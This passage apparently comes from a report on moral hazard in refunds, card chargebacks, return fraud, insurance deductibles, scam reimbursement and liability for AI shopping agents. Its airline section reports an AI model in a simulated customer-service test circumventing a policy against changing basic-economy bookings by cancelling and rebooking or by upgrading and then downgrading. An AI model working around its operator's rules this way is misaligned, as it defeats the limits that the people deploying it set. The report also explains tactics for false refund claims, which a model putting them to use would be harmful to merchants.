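Publicly funded compensation weakens the incentive most directly. It works like the shop's refund of a duplicate payment, except that taxpayers bear the loss. If the state charges the provider for the compensation, the incentive becomes stronger than with no protection.

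Protecting creditors mainly encourages the provider to borrow. On $10 billion of debt, a discount of 30 basis points would save it $30 million a year whether or not it fixed the duplicate payments. The guarantee matters more for rare errors large enough to bankrupt the provider, for instance if every copy of an agent made the same mistake at once and users sued. Lenders would normally worry about such claims and might insist on better testing, but a guarantee gives them less reason to do so. Cheap loans also let a provider with unreliable agents stay in business longer after customers start to leave.

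A government can keep a failing company's services running without protecting its owners or lenders. Banking authorities can already convert a failing bank's debt into shares, which keeps the bank open while its creditors take the loss. A state could similarly keep an AI service running under new owners long enough for customers to move. The original owners would still have reason to keep customers satisfied, because they would lose their investment if the company failed. Customers who expected the service to continue, though, might be less likely to keep a second provider ready. If enough of them went without one, the next failure would do more damage, which would make a rescue more credible.

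## Refund abuse and false card disputes

Shoppers can ask their bank to reverse a card payment and take the money back from the shop. This reversal is called a chargeback. Chargebacks protect people from card theft, missing parcels and double charges. But people can also profit from them by lying about what they bought or received, as they can from the generous return policies that many shops offer.

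### How a chargeback works

Suppose Nina buys headphones online for $80 and later tells her bank that they never arrived. Her bank is the issuer, because it issued her card. The shop has its own bank or payment company, the acquirer, and a card network such as Visa connects the two and writes the rules. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024) describes roughly these steps:

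1. The issuer asks Nina what went wrong and checks whether the rules allow a dispute.
2. The issuer sends the transaction back to the acquirer.
3. The acquirer looks into it and, if the dispute is valid, takes the $80 out of the shop's account.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a signed proof of delivery.

According to the payment company Valitor, if the issuer rejects the acquirer's evidence in a fraud dispute, the acquirer must either accept the loss or file for arbitration, where Visa, the card network, makes the final ruling.

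Visa sorts disputes into four categories: fraud, missing authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Processing errors include charging a customer twice for one purchase, though an AI agent that places two orders is a harder case. Consumer disputes include goods that broke, didn't match their description or never arrived.

If the shop can't answer the dispute, it loses the $80, the headphones and the staff time spent on the case. The acquirer pays only when the shop's account is empty. Visa tells merchants that most disputes come from poor handling of transactions, which better training would prevent. In those cases, the shop bears the loss and can also change the behaviour that caused it. But if Nina has the headphones and is lying, training the shop's staff won't change what she does.

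Shops can avoid some losses from false disputes by using Visa Secure, an extra identity check at online checkout. If the card issuer confirms the customer's identity through it, the shop is generally protected against a later claim that somebody else used the card, but not against a claim that the parcel never came.

### Lies, mistakes and regret

Friendly fraud is when a cardholder deliberately and falsely disputes a purchase they made. It is easy to confuse with three other situations.

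| What happened | What the cardholder tells the bank | Is the cardholder honest? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | "I didn't buy this" | Yes |
| The cardholder bought something but doesn't recognise the shop's name on the bill | "I didn't buy this" | Yes, but mistaken |
| The cardholder regrets a purchase and asks the shop for a refund | Nothing | Yes |
| The cardholder has the goods and wants the money back too | "I didn't buy this" or "It never came" | No |

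The shop often can't tell the first, second and fourth cases apart. It can reduce the second by billing under a name that customers recognise, as Visa recommends. The third becomes friendly fraud only if the cardholder skips the shop's refund process and lies to the bank.

Witten writes in *“Friendly Fraud” is on the rise* that friendly fraud "can account for up to 75% of all chargebacks". The figure is a maximum from Visa's internal reporting, and the article appears on the website of Verifi, a Visa subsidiary that sells dispute services. Witten defines friendly fraud as disputing "a legitimate intended purchase", so a count under that definition could include people who were confused rather than lying.

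The raw totals also don't show an epidemic of false disputes. Another Verifi article, Das's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) in the Pre-dispute and Pre-arbitration Environments*, reports that Visa sales without a card present grew 51% between 2019 and 2021, while chargebacks grew nearly 30%. If both figures cover the same kind of sale, chargebacks fell by about 14% relative to sales. The share of chargebacks that were dishonest could still have risen.

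### Why false claims pay

A shop that knows Nina is lying may still let her keep the money. Suppose that fighting a dispute takes $25 of staff time and the shop wins 40% of the disputes it fights. The smallest claim worth fighting is then

cost of fighting / chance of winning = $25 / 0.4 = $62.50.

The shop would contest a dispute over the $80 headphones but not one over a $40 shirt. Visa advises merchants that accepting a dispute they can't win may save them time and money. A claimant who learns roughly how large a claim must be before a shop contests it can stay below that amount and win every time.

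Fighting a small false claim might discourage the claimant from making another, but the next one may be against a different shop. The first shop would then pay for the dispute while its competitors benefit, so each shop fights fewer claims than would be best for all of them together.

Unlike the subjects in the laboratory markets, who learned from their losses, people who make false claims learn from getting away with them. Someone who gets $40 back after five minutes on a banking app learns that the bank believed the story and the shop didn't object, and can use that knowledge next time.

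Shops' own refund policies can be even easier to exploit. Fox News reports that retailers often issue refunds before inspecting the returned item, so a customer can send back something cheaper and still get the money. A shop may also refund a broken plate from a photograph, because paying for its return would be wasteful. A false claim used to require breaking a plate or finding a suitable photograph, but an image generator can now produce the picture in seconds. Sellers have reported receiving AI-generated pictures of damage, though individual reports don't show how common this is. In the toy model, image generators reduce the effort of making a false claim, so even a partial refund can make one worthwhile.

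### How much return fraud is there?

The *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), from the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, gives the most detailed recent American estimate and separates three kinds of behaviour. Fraud means getting something without paying for it, for example by returning an empty box. Abuse means exploiting a return policy, for example by wearing a dress once and sending it back, which retailers call wardrobing. Ordering three sizes and keeping one is neither fraud nor abuse, but it still costs the shop money.

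The survey covered 358 people who work in online retail at large US merchants. Those whose companies track fraud estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent, not counting wardrobing (using an item and then returning it) or ordering several sizes and returning the extras. Total returns were about $850 billion, so if fraudulent returns had the same average value as other returns, they would total about $76 billion. These are merchants' own estimates, so they can miss unnoticed fraud and include honest returns that looked suspicious. The federation represents retailers, and Happy Returns sells a service that checks returned goods.

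A second survey, of 2,006 shoppers, provides a rough check.

| Behaviour in the past year | All shoppers surveyed | Aged 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent back a different item | 20% | 39% |
| Sent back fewer items than claimed | 21% | 37% |
| Tampered with a shipping label | 20% | 38% |
| Sent back an empty box | 18% | 33% |
| Wore or used something, then returned it | 27% | 49% |

The first four are fraud. If each person who admitted to one of them did it once, and shoppers averaged about seven returns a year, these incidents would make up about 11% of returns, close to the merchants' figure. This agreement is weaker than it looks because everyone in the survey had returned something bought online, and a few careless respondents can greatly inflate the number who admit to something rare.

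Other estimates use different measures. Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* puts fraud involving goods bought online and returned in a shop at $4 billion, about 2% of the $208 billion in such returns reported in a company press release. Appriss Retail sells fraud detection, so it has no obvious reason to understate the figure. Fortune (2014) reported an earlier federation survey in which 60 retailers thought 5.5% of holiday returns were fraudulent. That survey covered a single season and a much smaller group, so the difference between 5.5% and 9% doesn't establish that fraud has increased.

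Many claimants may not think of themselves as criminals. *Why returns fraud is a top priority for reverse logistics in 2026* (2026) cites a finding by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, that 17% of adults didn't believe fraudulent refund claims were illegal. Among people aged 16 to 24, 35% said they were willing to lie for a refund.

### Visa's evidence rule

Visa has tried to make false denials easier to disprove. Its Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule, which took effect on 15 April 2023 according to Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023), applies when a cardholder denies making an online purchase. The shop must describe the item and identify two earlier purchases that the cardholder didn't dispute, made between 120 and 365 days before the dispute. At least two of four details must match across the purchases: the customer's login, the delivery address, the device and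 the internet address. One match must be the device or the internet address. If the evidence meets this standard, the loss moves to the issuer, as Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence Merchant FAQs* (2023) explains.

It makes sense for the card issuer to bear the loss. Each shop sees only the disputes against itself, whereas Nina's bank, which issued her card, can see every dispute she has made with it and can question her about them. But the bank may still choose to cover a small false claim rather than lose her as a customer.

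A claimant who understands the rule can avoid it. A first-time buyer has no earlier purchases to match, and the rule doesn't cover claims that a parcel never came. Nina could keep her headphones and claim from the start that they never arrived. If fraud disputes fell after 2023, claimants might have filed some of the false ones under another category instead.

The rule could also harm an honest cardholder. If a former partner who knows the login buys something from the old shared laptop, the device and login match even though the cardholder didn't make the purchase. The loss then falls first on the bank, which has a reason to doubt the cardholder's truthful claim.

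### Counting disputes

Visa also monitors merchants that attract many disputes. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for sales made without a card present:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions.

Visa lowered the limit for a merchant from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026 in most large markets, including the United States and the EU. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. Acquirers face a stricter limit of 0.5% across all their merchants, which gives them a reason to put pressure on a merchant long before it reaches 1.5%. Mastercard's programme starts at 100 chargebacks and a ratio of 1.5%, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*.

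The payment company Checkout.com's notice *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* gives the fee as $8 for each dispute or fraud report once a merchant has exceeded the limit more than once in 12 months. A shop with 100,000 online sales and 1,600 disputes and fraud reports a month was within the old limit but could pay $12,800 a month under the new one.

This gives careless and dishonest merchants a good reason to improve. But the ratio counts a false dispute the same as a true one, and winning the dispute doesn't generally remove it from the count. Visa leaves out disputes that the merchant settles early through an approved service, as well as fraud reports that meet the 2023 evidence standard. A shop near the limit can therefore protect itself by refunding customers before they complain to their bank. Basis Theory's *Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program 2026 updates* describes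 this tactic, in which a merchant refunds every customer who seems likely to start a dispute.

The two policies have opposite effects. In the earlier example, suppose sending strong evidence costs $5 and wins the dispute 90% of the time.

| Situation | Cost of fighting | Chance of winning | Smallest claim worth fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | $25 | 40% | $62.50 |
| Ordinary evidence, shop pays the $8 fee | $33 | 40% | $82.50 |
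| Evidence that meets the 2023 standard | $5 | 90% | $5.56 |

The evidence rule makes it worthwhile for the shop to contest nearly every false claim from a regular customer who denies a purchase. Monitoring makes the shop give in more often to claims the rule doesn't cover. In this example, the shop would now refund Nina's $80 without contesting her claim. Together, the two policies favour claimants who know to give a reason outside the evidence rule.

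### Return fees and repeat claimants

Retailers have responded to rising costs partly by charging for returns. In the federation's survey, 72% of merchants had started charging for at least one kind of return within the past year, and some of those charging cited fraud as a reason. ConsumerAffairs' *Buy online, return in-store* lists fees for mailed returns from $4.95 at Zara to $11.99 at T.J.Maxx. Many shops still accept the same goods free at the counter, where an employee can look inside the box.

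A flat return fee does little to deter fraud. Someone who returns an empty box for an $80 refund still gains $70 after a $10 fee, while an honest customer may not bother to return a $15 shirt that doesn't fit. ConsumerAffairs cites research in which 36% of shoppers said they wouldn't return an item if they had to pay. The fee works better against wardrobing because it acts like a rental charge, although $10 is a low price for renting a dress. Insurers similarly use an excess to discourage small claims.

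Merchants' experience is consistent with this doubt. Of those that introduced fees, 42% reported less return fraud and 44% reported more. Fees might push some customers from honest returns into false claims, or shops with growing fraud might be more likely to introduce fees. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Fees had clearer effects on total returns, which fell for 53% of these merchants, and on complaints, which rose for 47%.

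Tracking targets people who make false claims rather than all customers. Appriss Retail claims that shops can cut abusive returns by 90% without harming loyalty if they "warn and approve". The customer gets the refund but learns that the shop has noticed a pattern. This is plausible because a calculating claimant who is warned knows that the next attempt is riskier, while an honest customer loses little. But the company sells such systems, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

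Retailers may also ban repeat offenders, but they risk losing business. In Blue Yonder's *Nearly Half of Americans Who Shop With AI Have Returned a Recommended* (2026), 82% of Americans said they would shop less, or stop shopping, at a retailer that limited their returns because they returned things often. People don't always do what they tell a survey, and a retailer might be glad to lose some of its most frequent returners, but not good customers it had wrongly flagged.

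The share of flagged returns that are honest depends heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraudulent returns and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 9% of returns are fraudulent, then out of 1,000 returns it flags 72 fraudulent and about 46 honest ones, so nearly 40% of flagged returns are honest. If only 2% are fraudulent, about 75% of flagged returns are honest. A retailer that overestimates fraud will therefore trust its detector too much.

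Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* reports that Happy Returns partly guards against this by having a worker make the final decision after its AI system flags an item. In the federation's survey, 85% of merchants used AI or machine learning against return fraud, but only 45% found it effective. The survey gives figures for complaints and lost customers but not for honest people who were refused a refund, which one would need to judge whether tighter checks are worthwhile.

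Some shops instead let customers give up the protection. Amazon is testing lower prices on its Woot site for buyers who agree not to return an item. This should appeal most to people who rarely return things, and little to those who habitually wear clothes and then return them. Ending free returns wouldn't necessarily stop false claims, though. A buyer who couldn't return a jacket might falsely tell the card issuer that it arrived torn, and knowing the limits of return policies would help them exploit the issuer's dispute policy.

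### An airline's fare rule

In November 2025, Anthropic described how its model Claude Opus 4.5 got around an airline's rule in a simulated test of customer service. The model played the airline's employee. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the graders expected it to refuse them. Instead, it found two ways to help:

- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the passenger wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification".
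- It upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, changed the flights, which the policy allowed in that cabin, and in some cases moved the passenger back down.

Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes. Anthropic thought empathy for passengers seemed to drive the behaviour, since the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning about a passenger whose relative had died. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), reports that the company's announcement called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The longer technical document was more critical and described a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

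The test had other faults, so its scores are a poor measure of how often this happened. After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, but an older model's also rose, from 63% to 77.9%. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, partly because some official answers contradicted the airline's policy.

The written reasoning is better evidence because it shows that the model understood each rule, kept track of what each step would permit and put the steps in the right order. An agent with muddled preferences or false beliefs about the policy would have been less likely to find the route. Nina is also coherent if she correctly estimates her chance of success and chooses the claim with the highest expected gain. A safety net can therefore remove the losses from careless planning while agents still benefit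 from planning carefully to exploit it.

The inconsistency may be in the rules. When someone buys a dress, wears it to a wedding and returns it, the shop's records show a circular trade like the one in the fruit example. But the customer has used the dress, and the shop has paid for handling and perhaps cleaning. The shop accepted each trade under its own policy and ended up worse off, so the shop is the one losing to the money pump. The airline's policy had a similar flaw, because it prohibited a change but allowed a series of steps with the same result.

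The company that bears these losses wrote the rules and can change them. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loophole when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent modifications by any route. Under that stricter wording, though, the bereaved passenger would have to keep the original flight or buy another ticket. The wording worked on a model that was trying to follow the airline's instructions, but an agent working for the passenger would have no such duty and could use the new wording to find the routes that were still open.

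## Deductibles, coinsurance and caps

Insurers usually leave part of a loss with the customer, which saves the insurer money and should also give the customer a reason to stay careful. The deductible, which the British call an excess, is the first part of the loss, and the customer pays all of it. Coinsurance is a fixed share of the rest that the customer also pays. The cap is the most the insurer will pay.

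If L is the loss, D the deductible, c the coinsurance share and M the cap, the insured bears

min(L, D) + c × max(min(L, M) − D, 0) + max(L − M, 0).

The table uses a deductible of £100, a coinsurance share of 10% and a cap of £85,000.

| Loss | The insured bears | Share of the loss | Cost to the insured of one more pound of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £60 | 100% | £1 |
| £2,000 | £290 | 14.5% | 10p |
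| £20,000 | £2,090 | 10.5% | 10p |
| £100,000 | £23,590 | 23.6% | £1 |

Contracts apply deductibles, coinsurance and caps in different orders. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract for AI agents that subtracts the deductible before applying the cap. With that order, the insured bears £23,500 of a £100,000 loss.

Someone with the policy in the table has as much reason to prevent a £60 duplicate payment as someone with no insurance. They have too little reason to prevent larger mistakes, because they bear only part of the loss. A check that cost £300 and was certain to prevent a £2,000 loss wouldn't be worth buying, because the insured would save only £290. Above the cap, the insured again bears the whole of each extra pound lost, at least if they have the money to pay it.

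A thief can use the deductible too. Suppose a dishonest seller takes £4,500 from one customer over a year.

| How the seller takes £4,500 | The insured bears | The insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| One theft | £540 | £3,960 |
| 50 overcharges of £90, with a deductible on each | £4,500 | Nothing |
| 50 overcharges of £90, with one deductible a year | £540 | £3,960 |

If each theft stays below the deductible, the insurer receives no claims and has no reason to investigate the seller. The customer does have a reason, but £90 may not be worth an afternoon of complaints, and someone whose AI agent places dozens of orders a week may not notice the loss at all. Under a yearly deductible, repeated small thefts add up to a claim, but once the customer has paid the first £100, they pay only a tenth of each later loss that year and have less reason to prevent it.

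Customers can also gain by splitting a loss into several claims. A customer bears £23,590 of a single £100,000 claim, but only £10,180 in total across two £50,000 claims, because each stays under the cap. Insurers therefore have to define which losses count as a single event.

### Health insurance and the price of a visit

Patients who pay more for care may see the doctor less often without getting any better at telling which visits are worthwhile.

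In *What Does a Deductible Do?*, Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues (2017) examined how people reduce their medical spending when they face higher prices. Most of the evidence, including large randomised trials such as the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, suggests that people do spend less, but there was much less evidence on how they do it. The researchers studied a large American firm that had offered its employees free health care and then moved them all to a plan with a high deductible. The new plan covered the same doctors and treatments and paid 76% of costs on average. The firm also gave employees a lump sum about as large as the average amount they would now have to pay themselves.

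The change cut total medical spending by 11.8% to 13.8%. Patients could have saved money by finding cheaper doctors, and they were well placed to do so. Their median income was between $125,000 and $150,000, and the firm gave them an online tool for comparing prices. But Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found no evidence of price comparison in either of the first two years. In a survey during the first year, 22% of employees said they had logged in to the tool at least once, and 4% called themselves active users.

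Employees saved money by getting less care. They cut treatments that medical bodies consider low-value, but also preventive care and other services that were probably valuable, so the charge reduced waste without making patients better at recognising it.

They also misread the contract. Suppose a plan has a yearly deductible of $3,000 and 10% coinsurance after that, and a patient knows in February that she will need a $10,000 operation in November. If she has a $200 test now, she pays the full $200 at the desk, but the test also uses up $200 of her deductible, so the operation will cost her $180 less. Over the year, the test adds only $20 to her bills.

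In practice, patients responded to the price they faced at the time of care. They spent about 42% less while they were still under the deductible, even after the researchers adjusted for what care would cost them by the end of the year. The sickest quarter of patients also cut back, although they could be almost certain of passing the deductible. In the second year, patients were no better at working out the true price, but they responded more to the price they had faced at the end of the first year. A shortage of cash could explain part of this behavior, since a patient may not have $200 in February even if they will pass the deductible by November.

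Cardholders learned more from late fees than patients did from medical deductibles, at least for a few months. A late fee follows a particular mistake that the customer knows how to avoid next time. A medical deductible applies equally to useful and useless tests, and a patient who skips the February test never gets a bill showing that she saved only $20 rather than $200. People are therefore more likely to learn from paying part of a cost when the charge follows an identifiable error, as a car insurance deductible often does after an accident.

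### Northern Rock

Partial cover can also leave losses with people who have no control over the risk. In September 2007, savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. Britain had deposit insurance, but it covered only small balances in full. On the terms in the first table, a saver with £20,000 would lose £2,090 if the bank failed and nothing if she withdrew her money first.

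The saver couldn't make the bank borrow or lend more prudently, so her only precaution was to withdraw her money. Coinsurance in this case gave savers a reason to run. Full deposit cover removes that reason but also gives them less reason to care about the bank's risks.

### British victims of payment scams

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as their bank or by selling trainers that don't exist. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100.

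A payment firm may also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023), which wrote the rules, limited this test to four duties: to heed warnings, report the scam promptly, answer questions and cooperate with reporting to the police. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, the payment firm must prove that the customer showed a "significant degree of carelessness". Firms can't apply the test to vulnerable customers.

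The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP fraud* (2023) argued that a single excess would make clear to customers that they still needed to be careful. The regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reported that many in the industry had already warned that reimbursement would create moral hazard, especially if firms could refuse claims only for gross negligence.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found no evidence that customers had become less cautious in the first year of the rules. The evidence behind this finding is thin, though. Repeat claims were already rising before the rules began and didn't accelerate afterwards, but the data miss anyone who claimed from two different firms. Firms rejected about 4% of cases for lack of caution, but they hadn't recorded such cases before, so nobody can say whether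 the share has changed. The rate also varied widely between firms. One rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others never rejected a claim for this reason.

Some payment firms disagreed with the finding. One told Frontier Economics that customers no longer had any incentive to check a stranger selling trainers on Facebook Marketplace, but admitted that it couldn't prove any effect. Consumer groups said there was no evidence of widespread moral hazard. In a survey, 53% of scam victims who got their money back were confident of being reimbursed if it happened again, compared with 25% of people who had never been scammed. That confidence could make people careless, but the survey didn't measure how carefully they pay.

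In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the rules, so the first-year result is little evidence of how customers will behave once most of them do. It is also little evidence that the excess works, because a charge can't make people more careful if they don't know it exists. Payment firms that had belonged to an earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme deducted the excess in 53% of cases, and other firms in 93%. Comparing repeat victims who had paid the excess with those who hadn't would be a better test of whether losing £100 makes people more careful, although the two groups of firms differ in other ways.

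The effect on payment firms is easier to see. The value of scams was about 21% lower after the rules began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing before, now had to pay half. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway, and the rules applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. But firms told the evaluators that reimbursement had prompted or sped up their investment in fraud controls. Moving the loss to a party that could prevent it seems to have worked, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that the £100 excess works on customers.

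Small scams proved harder to stop. The number of purchase scam payments rose by more than 10%, and advance-fee scam payments rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. Carelessness could explain this, since the firms that worried about moral hazard expected it in small purchases, but weak detection could explain it equally well. One firm described prevention of small one-off payments as "almost non-existent", because so many alerts would swamp its staff and annoy honest customers. There are also signs that criminals ask for several small payments instead of one large one, which they could do to avoid alerts without knowing about the excess.

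People have also tested the scheme's other limits. It excludes ordinary disputes about poor or missing goods, and for every 100 confirmed scams, firms rejected seven claims because they were such disputes. Suspected false claims rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, though a few firms accounted for the whole increase and confirmed cases made up only 0.2% of claims. The scheme also excludes transfers abroad, and consumers' losses to scams using such transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics couldn't tell how much of that rise the rules had caused. If the rules caused all of it, the scheme's net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Even that range includes £18 million of fraud reductions that the evaluators assumed but couldn't yet observe.

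The cap has mattered little, because more than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below it. The caution test also seems to have remained a minor obstacle, as firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the 18 months to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

### Who should carry an AI agent's deductible

An AI agent has no money, so a deductible can change its behaviour only through whoever pays it. The user can set a lower budget, write clearer instructions or read the receipts, but only the provider can train the agent to check an account before it retries a payment.

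Suppose a provider's agents make 100,000 duplicate payments of $60 in a year, and the provider could prevent them all for $1 million. In the table, whoever holds the insurance is also responsible for the loss, coinsurance is 10%, and no cap applies. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Who holds the insurance | Deductible | Users bear | Provider bears | Insurer pays | Provider's gain from the fix |
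|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $100 per payment | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Provider | $100 per payment | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Provider | $500,000 per year | 0 | 1.05 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

When users carry the deductible, they bear the whole $6 million in losses too small to claim, and the provider loses nothing unless they leave. When the provider carries the same deductible, the fix saves it six times what the fix costs. A yearly deductible of $500,000 is barely enough to preserve this incentive. One of $400,000 would remove it, because the provider would then bear only $960,000, which is less than the fix costs.

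The provider should therefore carry the deductible for faults in the agent's habits. A smaller deductible for users makes sense where they control the risk, such as when they give an agent a vague order and a large budget. Someone then has to decide which kind of mistake occurred, and each side will want to blame the other. Current practice is closer to the first row of the table. According to Xu and colleagues, providers often disclaim liability for losses from their agents' errors, and users go uncompensated.

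A large deductible also works only if the company can pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for firms whose possible liabilities exceed their assets. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little more to fear from a $50 million loss than from a $2 million one.

### Premiums and audits in place of losses

An insurer that absorbs a loss can still pass on its lesson by charging careless customers more, but it has to know who they are. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models this for professional firms that use AI and must decide whether to keep their staff skilled enough to catch its errors. Let r be the share of damages that the firm keeps, and q the probability that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the staff are. If the insurer adds no profit margin, the reward for keeping them skilled is

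full saving in damages × [r + (1 − r)q].

For example, a firm promises to pay a client £1 million if an AI error gets through. The chance is 1% with skilled staff and 3% without them, so skilled staff save £20,000 on average. If the firm insures 90% of the promised payment and the insurer never audits, the premium is the same with or without skilled staff, and they save the firm only £2,000. An audit that succeeds half the time raises this saving to £11,000, and one that always succeeds restores the full £20,000.

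In Bauer's model, more insurance cover widens the range of jobs on which clients can tell skilled firms from unskilled ones, but only if the insurer audits. The effect is larger when the audit is more reliable. The model therefore implies that an insurer would have to audit to replace the lost feedback. It is theoretical, though, and a real audit might reward good paperwork more than skilled staff.

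Trout describes cases in which insurers reduced harm by enforcing safety codes, paying for research and spreading better equipment, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to reduce harm most in rare catastrophes and least in small accidents involving a company's own customers. Customers already punish a company for such accidents by leaving, so an insurer adds less incentive to prevent them.

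A duplicate payment is one such small accident. But a refund removes much of the customer's reason to leave, so there may be nobody to correct the provider. If insurers could monitor small mistakes cheaply, they could be more useful here than Trout's argument suggests.

Most insurers don't yet price the behaviour of AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, so a business with a careless agent can pay the same premium as one with a careful agent. In surveys, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

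Past claims are a poor guide to prices when agents change every few months. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers test agents directly, use the scores to set premiums and work with the companies that supply the models to monitor customers' controls. The lead author's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market, but insurers would still learn more from testing agents before each renewal than from a questionnaire. The same report advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the model suppliers, because three of them account for over 80% of use and one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. This exclusion protects insurers but leaves the loss with businesses that can't retrain the model.

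Xu and colleagues go further and propose pricing each task from a record of what the agent did, who the customer was and what the agent could have damaged. In their simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A flat price for the whole product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while agents doing financial work received a subsidy of up to $55,000. No suitable history of real claims exists, so these amounts come from rules the researchers wrote to turn actions into losses. The improvement may be smaller with real claims.

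Because better prices don't stop an agent from deleting a database, Xu and colleagues also let the insurer pause a task for human review, or run it in an isolated copy of the system, when the expected saving in claims is at least as large as the cost of stepping in. In a test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, again with losses calculated by rule, these interventions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

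The rule is based on claims, however, and losses below the deductible don't produce any. Suppose a review costs $5 and the policy has a $100 deductible and 10% coinsurance. A payment with a 1% chance of a $2,000 error has an expected claim of $17.10, so the insurer pays for the review. A payment with a 20% chance of a $60 duplicate has an expected loss of $12 but an expected claim of zero, so the insurer lets it through without review. The insurer could raise the premium of any provider that logs many small losses, but the provider would then save money by logging fewer of them.

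## Who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing

Leah, a shopper in the United States, asks an AI agent to buy a 40-litre backpack for no more than $100. The agent misreads a product page and spends $80 on a 20-litre one, and the shop sends exactly what the agent ordered. The loss is smaller than most insurance deductibles, so insurance is unlikely to cover it. Whether Leah gets her money back depends on the shop's terms, how she paid and any promise from her card company.

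### Target's terms

The American retailer Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026 to prepare for shopping through Google's Gemini. Orders placed by an agent the customer has authorised are now "considered transactions authorized by you", Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. The customer must let the agent into her Target account, where it can place and return orders, among other things, according to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* quotes another clause that makes her responsible for reviewing the agent's activity and promptly reporting anything outside the permissions she gave. She can revoke its access at any time, according to ConductAtlas.

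Leah can still return the backpack under the normal policy. She loses some time, and Target pays to handle the return. If she leaves the parcel unopened until the return period ends, she loses the whole $80. These terms don't require Google to pay anything in either case, though Leah may stop using Gemini.

Leah will notice the error as soon as she opens the parcel, but she can't retrain the agent, only reword her next request or revoke its access. A provider could also make errors less annoying by having the agent arrange the return. Leah would then have less reason to leave, shops would handle more returns, and the agent could go on misreading product pages.

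### Regulation E and Regulation Z

If the shop won't take the backpack back, Leah may turn to her bank. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person makes without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer (Bankers Compliance, *Regulation E*). The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, an AI agent's payment therefore counts as authorised even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Leah can notify the bank to protect herself against later payments, but she can't recover the $80 the agent has already spent.

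The rule doesn't fit AI agents neatly, because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The simplest solution is to treat Leah as having given access to the company that runs the agent, which leads to the same result.

Regulation Z covers credit cards and gives Leah two possible claims. She could argue that the payment was unauthorised, but authority includes apparent authority, which depends on how things reasonably looked to others. According to Mondaq's analysis, apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. She could instead claim a billing error. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), billing errors include charges for goods that the consumer or her "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. CFPB's *Comment for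 1026.13* gives the examples of the wrong quantity, a late delivery and goods different from those agreed. Complaints about the quality of goods that the consumer has accepted don't qualify.

Leah's claim looks weak because the shop agreed to sell a 20-litre backpack and delivered one. Her claim would be strong if the agent had ordered the right size and the shop had sent the wrong one.

| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
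|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered the wrong size and the shop sent it | Authorised, so Leah pays | Probably authorised and delivered as agreed, so Leah should pay |
| The agent ordered the right size and the shop sent the wrong one | Leah has no comparable claim through her bank | Billing error, so the shop pays |
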